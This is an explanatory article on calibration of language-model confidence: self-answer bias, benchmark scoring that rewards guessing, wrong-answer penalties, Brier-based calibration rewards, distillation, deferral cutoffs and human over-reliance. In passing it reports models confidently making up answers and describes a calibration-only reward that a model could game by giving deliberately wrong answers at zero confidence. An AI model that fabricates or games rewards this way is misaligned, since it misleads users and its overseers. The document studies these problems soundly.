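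Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's part, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's part.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is right. That would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but here the researchers had supplied all four options, three of them wrong. Chatbots often agree with users too readily, but that would have produced the opposite result. Base models normally have no explicit way to tell their own text from someone else's, as Kadavath and colleagues pointed out, and a chat template provides one.

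Models also overrate their own side in debates. In Prasad and Nguyen's *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models debated identical copies of themselves, so their average confidence should have been 50%. It began at 64% and rose to 75% by the final round, much as some agents become more confident while working on tasks they will fail. When the prompt told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence began at 50% but still rose to 57%.

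As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose letting the model answer as usual, then showing it the answer as if a user had written it and asking for its confidence. On MMLU, this lowered the ECE by an average of 0.10 with P(True), 0.18 with percentages and 0.26 with phrases. It also helped on average in tests with open-ended answers, including mathematics. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the reduction on MMLU was 0.08 to 0.11.

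These gains don't show that the models became better at recognizing their mistakes. Three-quarters of the answers in the main test were wrong, so lower confidence alone would have improved an overconfident model's calibration. The study doesn't report AUROC, and the drop in confidence didn't clearly differ between right and wrong answers. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for some of the effect.

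Still, the method takes little compute and needs no retraining or labeled answers. Another approach that avoids labeled answers uses a base model to correct a post-trained model's confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used Gemma 3 12B to correct DeepSeek-V3 on medical exam questions, which left an ECE of 0.067. The base model can therefore come from a different developer, which is useful when a company releases only the post-trained version of its model.

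## Rewards that pay for guessing, and rewards that pay for calibration

Most benchmarks reward guessing, and post-training can do the same. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a model with probability q of being right averages q points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so guessing is never worse.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argues that this scoring helps explain why models still make up answers after extensive post-training. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but on an ordinary benchmark, guessing one still has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

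*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but makes far more errors. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same comparison. The more cautious model got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%, while the other got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the second model higher.

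Guessing begins in pretraining. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but not arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many similar facts don't appear at all. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

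The proof assumes that the base model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the text it learned from. Post-training is supposed to replace many of the model's guesses with "I don't know", which makes those probabilities match the text less closely. Some loss of this kind of calibration is therefore desirable, but that doesn't justify stating 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time.

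### A penalty that sets the threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points instead of scoring zero. The expected score for answering is then

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L,

which is above zero only when q > L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a threshold t, the penalty has to be

L = t / (1 − t).

A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. At exactly 75% confidence, the expected score is 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as for abstaining. The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds, but the *Nature* version has the right figure.

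AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1. With that penalty, the cautious OpenAI model would score 22 − 26 = −4 on SimpleQA and the other would score 24 − 75 = −51, which reverses their order by accuracy. With a penalty of 3, the scores would be −56 and −201. A model that abstained on every question would score zero and beat both.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an open rubric. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for an elevator. If the penalty is hidden, a model that suits one use will guess too much or too little for another. If the penalty is stated, one model could in principle do best under every penalty, much as students adjust their guessing to an exam's rules. Several national exams in India penalize wrong answers, and the SAT used to.

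*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes changing existing benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests, because developers focus most on the main scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks it lists, nine give no credit for abstaining. They include the graduate-level science test GPQA, the software test SWE-bench and *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose calibration error doesn't affect its accuracy score. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains something made up.

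This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that companies choose data, algorithms and finished models by their benchmark scores, but they don't measure the effect. Google and OpenAI face much the same public benchmarks, yet their equally capable models guess at very different rates on AA-Omniscience. A developer can therefore apparently reduce guessing without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

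The scoring also treats every error as equally bad. As the preprint acknowledges, it has no category for an answer that hedges, leaves out a doubtful detail or asks a question. It doesn't fit ambiguous questions either, because whether an answer is right can depend on what the user meant.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain but gives it no information about how likely it is to be right. A model that is 95% confident in every answer will answer at any confidence threshold below 95%, however often it is wrong.

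Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, four leading models of late 2025, on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

The same experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, the method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With the penalty in the prompt, it beat the ordinary model at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the model used its second answer there to pick the better of the two, not to decide whether to abstain.

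Smaller models respond much less. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested three training stages of each of four open models, 12 in total, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on an average of 20% of factual questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Reporting only the jump from 20% to 91% would have made the models look very responsive to the scoring.

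Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this, because the models barely applied the threshold even when they didn't have to estimate anything. In another test, Moon gave them a proposed answer along with its probability of being right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. An answer with a 70% chance of being right is worth giving at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

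Results for other models vary with the questions. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), stating a penalty in the prompt made no difference on MedQA, which consists of medical exam questions, but several models abstained on GPQA. GPT-4o abstained most when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Even then, it abstained on just 21% of the questions.

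*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models the penalty and asked them to state their confidence and use it to decide whether to answer. According to Moon's summary, abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose, but scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold directly to the stated confidences. The models' stated confidence therefore contained useful information that they didn't act on.

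These experiments mostly test whether finished models follow a new scoring rule, but the incentive argument is mainly about training or selecting models by that rule. The evidence there is mixed too. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier, failed attempts to train one model to follow any threshold in its prompt. One team suspected that drawing thresholds from the whole range during training made the task too noisy to learn. Moon reports that in *Honesty over Accuracy*, a single model trained with varying penalties responded only weakly, but separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well at high penalties. Penalizing errors in the reward can evidently change behavior, but it is harder to get one model to adjust to whatever penalty a user states.

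### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, software checks the answer, and training makes successful responses more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This creates the same incentive to guess as an ordinary benchmark, and gives the model no incentive to state its confidence honestly.

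Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a different reward, which they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and earns

reward = y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier score for that one answer. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, while a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01.

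To see what this encourages, suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected Brier score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier for proper scoring rules, so

expected reward = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, c, equals p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%.

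Both parts of the reward are necessary. If training used only the Brier score, a model would lose 0.24 on average for an answer with well-calibrated 60% confidence, but nothing for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. It could then get a perfect score by always giving wrong answers with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration have this weakness.

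Replacing the Brier score with log loss brings the problem back, even though log loss is also a proper scoring rule. With honest confidence, the expected reward would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, which is less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence. A real attempt with honestly stated confidence would score above zero only if p were above about 65%. Log loss has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the one point for a right answer, while the Brier score can't because it never exceeds 1.

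### Ordinary rewards and calibration rewards compared

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which come with paragraphs of source text. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The RLCR model answered each question, then wrote an analysis of its uncertainty, and then stated its confidence.

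For comparison, they trained the same base model with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward, and also trained a separate model of the same size to predict whether its answers were right. The unfamiliar tasks in the table are six other question sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
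|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward and separate predictor | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because accuracy rose by 23 points. The trained model's accuracy was 63%, so its error would be 0.37 if it claimed certainty every time, and its AUROC of 0.50 is consistent with that. If the base model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%, so training probably raised it to nearly 100%. On the unfamiliar tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, the extra confidence raised the error from 0.40 to 0.46.

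RLCR was almost as accurate on HotpotQA as the model trained with the ordinary reward, and far better calibrated. Its AUROC also rose, so it didn't just become less confident about everything. Part of the gain came from writing the analysis, but most came from the reward. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09. When the model with the ordinary reward wrote the same kind of analysis, its error was still 0.34.

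When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the ordinary reward and RLCR again gave nearly equal accuracy (72.9% and 72.7%), but RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Here the separate predictor was as well calibrated as RLCR and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. Training the model on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR also raised its AUROC to 0.78, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

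The largest remaining problem is unfamiliar questions. RLCR's error on them is 0.21, about half the base model's but seven times RLCR's error on HotpotQA. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. The results show that a right-or-wrong reward isn't the only way to gain accuracy, but they come from a single 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't show how well the alternative would work in the largest models.

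### Learning from a teacher that has seen the answer

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempt, and the teacher gives the probabilities it would have assigned to each token. In recent versions, the teacher is often the same model with extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The student learns to write what it would have written with that help.

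*The Illusion of Certainty: Decoupling Capability and Calibration in On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects confidence. Tomov and colleagues' paper on ambiguous questions has the same main title. Suppose the student solves a chemistry problem in three of eight attempts. The teacher is given the solution, so it can justifiably state nearly 100% confidence. The student learns to imitate the teacher's whole response, including the stated confidence. When a user later asks a similar question, the student doesn't have the solution but still states nearly 100% confidence.

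The bias arises because developers choose hints that help, such as correct solutions and successful attempts, so the teacher succeeds more often than the student can on its own. If training also used unhelpful hints in the right proportion, the teacher's average success rate would match the student's, and imitating the teacher's confidence would do less harm.

The correction, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), changes only the confidence. The student attempts each training question several times, usually eight, and software checks the answers. If three of eight are right, the software replaces the confidence in both the student's response and the teacher's prompt with 3/8. One attempt per question wouldn't be enough, because the confidence could then only be 0 or 1.

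Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested the correction on two open models, using chemistry questions and tasks that involve choosing the right software tool:

| Model and task | Accuracy, ordinary distillation | Accuracy, CaOPD | ECE, ordinary distillation | ECE, CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 80.6% | 80.3% | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 66.2% | 70.9% | 0.298 | 0.133 |
| OLMo 3 7B, chemistry | 63.0% | 64.0% | 0.286 | 0.241 |
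| OLMo 3 7B, tool use | 68.0% | 67.6% | 0.314 | 0.180 |

The correction reduced accuracy little or not at all. Its effect on calibration was small for chemistry and much larger for tool use. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry, the overall error changed little, but average confidence went from 13 points above accuracy to 3 points below it.

It is less clear how much better the corrected models separated right answers from wrong ones. The paper reports how often a right answer has strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry, this rate rose from 0.571 to 0.669. AUROC counts each tie as half a win, so it could have been anywhere from 0.571 to 0.786 before the correction and from 0.669 to 0.835 after it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from breaking ties, because the uncorrected model often stated the same high confidence.

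The results also don't fully support the claim that distillation makes overconfidence worse. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tried two distillation methods on each combination of model and task. Average confidence rose in all eight cases, as their theory predicts. But accuracy rose by more, so the gap between them narrowed in every case, although the paper says it widened. As with the ordinary reward on HotpotQA, the gap doesn't show the rise in confidence because accuracy rose too.

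The harm is easier to see on an unfamiliar task. After Qwen3-8B was trained on tool use, its accuracy on chemistry rose from 30.9% to 36.7%, but its average confidence rose from 90% to 96% and its calibration got slightly worse, with the error rising from 0.587 to 0.599. With CaOPD, the error was 0.358, which is better but still large.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues also tested RLCR and found it 4 to 9 points less accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning in their four tests. In Damani and colleagues' own tests, the loss was less than one point on the kinds of question they trained on. Zhang, Peng and colleagues had to adapt a competing method to their own tasks, so they may not have tuned it as well. But the proof that honest confidence doesn't reduce accuracy applies only to the best possible policy, which training may not find.

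### High accuracy with good calibration

If gains in capability necessarily damaged calibration, the most accurate models should have poor calibration. Zhang, Peng and colleagues gave the chemistry questions to 12 leading models, and the most accurate was also the best calibrated. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the Brier score each model would get by stating its own overall accuracy as its confidence every time:

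| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier | Brier with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.027 | 0.090 | 0.136 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 87.4% | 0.155 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 99.7% | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.202 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 60.8% | 0.106 | 0.173 | 0.232 |

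Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score is well below what constant confidence would give, so it must have stated higher confidence on answers that were more likely to be right. Its low calibration error therefore didn't come just from stating about the right average confidence. All 12 accuracies are consistent with a test of 210 questions, and on a test that small, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show a calibration error of a few hundredths by chance.

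The three models in the middle rows have almost the same accuracy, but their calibration errors range from 0.080 to 0.278, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence was near certainty on almost everything, while GPT-5.4 was moderately overconfident and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident on average. Zhang, Peng and colleagues describe a "scaling law of miscalibration", but their results vary widely between models and don't show the regular relationship a law would require.

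The good result for Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't extend to *Humanity's Last Exam*, where the model had a large calibration error. A capable model can be well calibrated on questions that suit it, but its confidence may not fall enough when the questions get much harder. Anthropic hasn't disclosed enough about Opus 4.6's training to show whether a calibration reward or something else produced the good result.

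### What companies publish about calibration

GPT-4's technical report included calibration plots, but the major developers seem to have left them out of later reports. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, checked the reports for about two dozen later model releases from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, and found no calibration metrics in any of them. Some reports give accuracy on factual tests such as SimpleQA, but none compares the model's confidence with how often it is right.

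The survey dates from November 2026, but the newest models it covers are GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, so it is not evidence about the reports for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reached the same conclusion in a smaller survey, but their survey covers some of the same documents.

Companies may also measure calibration without putting it in a release report. Hu and colleagues note that when OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in 2024, it found that every model it tested stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini gave the rates of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Readers can use these rates to calculate either model's score under any penalty for wrong answers, but they can't tell from them whether its stated confidence is reliable.

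Hu and colleagues argue that calibration won't improve by itself as models become more capable. They cite Cao and colleagues' study of base models, but this is weak evidence because the study's measure doesn't depend on whether answers are right. The chemistry results are better evidence, since models with nearly equal accuracy had very different calibration errors.

Hu and colleagues want every benchmark to report a measure such as ECE or the Brier score alongside accuracy. That would be an improvement, but neither score would have revealed the problem with the ordinary reward in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA test. Both scores improved there, falling from 0.53 to 0.37, while AUROC dropped to chance.

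## When a model's own confidence can be relied on

Training can make a model's confidence more accurate, but the improvement may not carry over to new subjects. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained models to predict their own accuracy. On questions similar to the training questions, the predictions tracked how likely the model was to be right. On less familiar questions, they mostly tracked how consistently the model chose the same answer, even if that answer was wrong.

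### Training ten models to predict their own accuracy

Yax and colleagues used ten small open models and three collections of multiple-choice questions: academic questions from MMLU-Pro, medical questions from MedMCQA, and arithmetic problems generated by software. The academic and arithmetic questions came in versions with 4 and 10 options, which made five question sets. They divided each set by topic so that they could, for example, train a model on surgery and anatomy and test it on ophthalmology.

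The models answered without written reasoning, and the researchers read the probability each model gave to every option. They defined

accuracy = the probability of the right option

consistency = 1 − (entropy over the options) / log(number of options).

Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option. A model that gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if that option is wrong. A confidence score based only on consistency would be the same in both cases.

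The researchers added a small adapter and a probe to each model and trained them to predict the original model's accuracy before it answered. The adapted model could no longer answer questions, so a working system would also need the original model.

Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on the test topics was only 0.04. After training, it was 0.73, and it rose for every model and question set. Some of the gain may come from reading the confidence with a probe instead of asking the models to state it, and a correlation doesn't measure calibration.

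### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

The results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, show the difference between subjects:

| Test questions | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the trained confidence never fell below 25%, the success rate of a random guess. But on many questions the model reliably chose the same wrong option, so its accuracy was close to zero, and its confidence on many of these questions was far too high.

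Yax and colleagues attribute the better arithmetic result to the similarity between the test and training topics. The test topic was multiplication by one-digit numbers, and the training problems included multiplication by larger numbers and addition of one-digit numbers. The medical training set had no topic as similar to ophthalmology. When the arithmetic-trained models were tested on academic and medical questions, their confidence also tracked how consistent their answers were.

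Consistency was also the first thing the models learned to follow. After more training on academic or medical questions, their confidence matched their accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test topics. The models had apparently learned how often they answered the training questions correctly, which an outside observer could also have learned.

The evidence that similarity is the cause is weaker. Distance from the training data explained only about a quarter of the variation in whether confidence matched accuracy or consistency better. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, distance explained almost nothing. Confidence still followed consistency, but it no longer followed accuracy much better on arithmetic.

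Training of this kind can therefore help identify unstable answers in a new subject, but it may miss errors that a model makes consistently, such as Gemma's repeated answer of *The Gangster*. Someone who wants to use the confidence scores for legal questions should include legal questions in the training data, or at least test the scores on them.

A small experiment suggests that a model's stated confidence can sometimes reveal its consistent errors, though Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside a model, because a false belief learned from its training text can look the same as a true one. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave two models 100 trivia questions and sampled three extra answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the original answer in four of one model's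 nine errors and two of the other's eight. Stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among the samples did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 compared with 0.765 and 0.790.

If the first model had been as confident in those four repeated errors as in its right answers, its AUROC could have been at most (5 + ½ × 4) / 9, or 0.78. Its stated confidence must therefore have been lower for most of them. Stated confidence can evidently catch consistent errors, but 17 errors in total are too few to show how often it does.

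### One answer or the model's success rate

Before answering a question, the models in Yax and colleagues' experiment predicted how likely they were to get it right. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from confidence in a single answer. They use "capability calibration" for agreement between confidence and the model's success rate on a question, and "response calibration" for agreement between confidence and the correctness of one response.

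Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and is right seven times. A confidence of 70% matches its success rate. But each answer is either right or wrong, so a perfect judge of individual answers would give 100% to the seven right ones and 0% to the three wrong ones.

The Brier score shows the difference. A forecast of 70% has no error if the model's success rate is 70%. But scoring it against each answer separately gives an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, by the formula given earlier for honest confidence. This penalizes the forecast for variation in the model's answers that the forecast correctly predicted.

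Agreement among samples is different again, because the samples can agree on a wrong answer.

A user needs to know whether the answer they received is right. The model's success rate on a question matters more when software has to decide which model should handle the question, or whether to try several times. If each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Trying several times helps only if there is a way to identify a successful attempt, such as running tests on a computer program.

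Yang, Wu and colleagues tested this on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. They compared two ways to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. One used perfect knowledge of whether a single sampled answer was right, and the other used a simple probe trained to estimate the success rate. For one attempt, their mean squared errors were similar, at 0.054 for the single answer and 0.047 for the probe. For 64 attempts, the errors were 0.154 and 0.013.

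A model's estimates of its own success rate can be useful in one subject and misleading in another. On the hard factual questions of SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B's stated estimates had a Brier score of 0.467, worse than the 0.311 expected from random numbers. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, they scored 0.046, far better than random.

### When 95% confidence means 75% accuracy

Suppose acting on a right answer gains $1 and acting on a wrong one costs $9. By the same rule as for agents, acting is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 90% chance of being right. An answer stated at 95% seems to qualify. If such answers really are right 95% of the time, the expected value of acting on one is

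0.95 × $1 − 0.05 × $9 = $0.50.

But if they are right only 75% of the time, it is

0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $9 = −$1.50.

Over 100 answers, an expected gain of $50 becomes an expected loss of $150. Ignoring the model and doing nothing would be better.

As with agents, an operator who has kept records can correct for this by raising the cutoff, unless even the most confident answers are right less than 90% of the time.

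A low average error rate can hide losses on less confident answers. Suppose the model gives 800 answers at 99% confidence, of which 97% are right, and 200 at 95% confidence, of which 75% are right. That is 74 errors in 1,000 answers, or 7.4%, which is below 10%. Acting on all of them gains $260, but acting on only the 800 more confident answers would gain $560, because the other 200 lose $300. The operator should therefore check the error rate of answers just above the cutoff as well as the overall rate.

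### Setting a cutoff from labeled examples

In the same study that found nearly constant confidence in small models, Shen tested certified deferral, a way to set a confidence cutoff with a statistical guarantee. The operator collects 200 questions with known answers from the intended task and records the model's answer and stated confidence for each. For every possible cutoff, software counts how many answers reach it and how many of those are wrong, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, with a margin for the small sample.

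The software picks the lowest confidence cutoff for which the upper limit on the error rate is no higher than the operator allows. The model answers questions when its confidence is at or above the cutoff, and a person answers the rest. If no cutoff qualifies, a person answers every question. With at least 95% probability, the true error rate among the model's answers is within the operator's limit, provided that later questions come from the same source as the earlier ones.

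The observed error rate may have to be well below the budget. With a budget of 10%, a fixed cutoff with 200 answers above it passes only if no more than 12 are wrong, an observed rate of 6%. The test has to be stricter when many cutoffs are tried, because one of them might pass by luck. With 20 candidates, no more than eight of the 200 answers can be wrong.

Shen applied this to 11 models on two question sets, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. With an error budget of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations qualified:

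| Model and questions | Errors if the model answers everything | Share the model answers | Errors among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

All three stayed within the budget on new questions. But on ARC-Challenge, the 14B model qualified because it was accurate enough to answer almost everything, and its confidence did little to filter out errors. Confidence helped more on TruthfulQA, where using it lowered the error rate by about a third, but a person had to handle more than half the questions.

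With a budget of 10%, none of the combinations qualified, so none would be certified for the $9 decision. The 14B model's error rate on ARC-Challenge was below 10%, but 200 questions weren't enough to establish this. By a rough calculation, it would take about 2,000. Larger models than these may do better.

### Checking the cutoff again

The guarantee no longer applies if the task changes. Shen applied cutoffs chosen on ARC-Challenge for five models to TruthfulQA, and all five models exceeded the 20% error limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B answered 96% of the questions and got about half of those wrong.

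Adjusting the confidence scores separately for each task helped some models. Gemma 3 12B went from 12.6 points over the budget to 0.9 points over, but the share of questions it answered fell from 99% to 35%. Llama stayed about 30 points over because its confidence scores contained too little information about which answers were wrong.

Even a small change to the prompt can alter decisions based on a model's confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept the models' answers fixed and asked for confidence again in equivalent wording. With a confidence cutoff of 80%, between 4% and 9% of decisions changed.

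A model update can change which measure of confidence works best. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that assess other models' writing. Researchers had generally recommended using the assessing models' token probabilities over their stated confidence. In Hsiao's tests of OpenAI models, token probabilities no longer had the advantage in the GPT-5 generation, and stated confidence held up better on subjective judgments.

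Hsiao also tried warning models about overconfidence and having them argue both sides before deciding. This improved calibration, but it made older models noticeably less accurate, while newer ones lost little accuracy. The study covers only judging tasks, but it gives operators a good reason to rerun their labeled questions after every update, even if the new model is more capable.

### How people respond to confident wording

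Most users have no confidence cutoff and judge an answer partly by how it sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions with only the beginning of an AI's response, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer themselves. They relied on strongly worded responses about 65% of the time.

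In a separate test on academic questions, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong (11% in English and 18% in Mandarin). Rathi and colleagues multiply the rates of reliance and error to estimate that people would rely on a wrong answer nearly 10% of the time when the wording is strong. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different questions. Relying on an answer that is right 85% of the time can be sensible when mistakes do little harm, but it would be a bad policy in the $9 example.

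Hedging works better in some languages than in others. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. Models rarely express uncertainty unless prompted to. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements more than on strongly worded ones, so removing phrases like "I'm certain" wouldn't solve the problem.

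In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63% right, so people who expected the models' normal accuracy would have guessed too high.

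Steyvers and colleagues also changed the wording of the explanations to match the models' internal confidence. This brought people's estimates closer to the truth and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar benefit when researchers added hedges to exactly the model contributions they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of those contributions fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct ones didn't change significantly. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of 42 fell on correct contributions, and people became less likely to think those were correct.

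Experience does not reliably correct people's trust in a model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants followed a model's advice 83% of the time from the first trial of one experiment. Their reliance fell to about chance only when they had been very confident in their own answer and feedback showed that the model was consistently unhelpful. Users who ask about things they don't know usually have neither that confidence nor that feedback.

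### Estimating a score before and after a test

People also have trouble judging their own performance, but they sometimes learn from doing a task. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University, compared people with chatbots on five tasks. In three of them, participants and chatbots estimated their total score both before and after the main round. The table shows the average distance between estimated and actual scores:

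| Participant | Sketches (20): before → after | Trivia (22): before → after | University facts (30): before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

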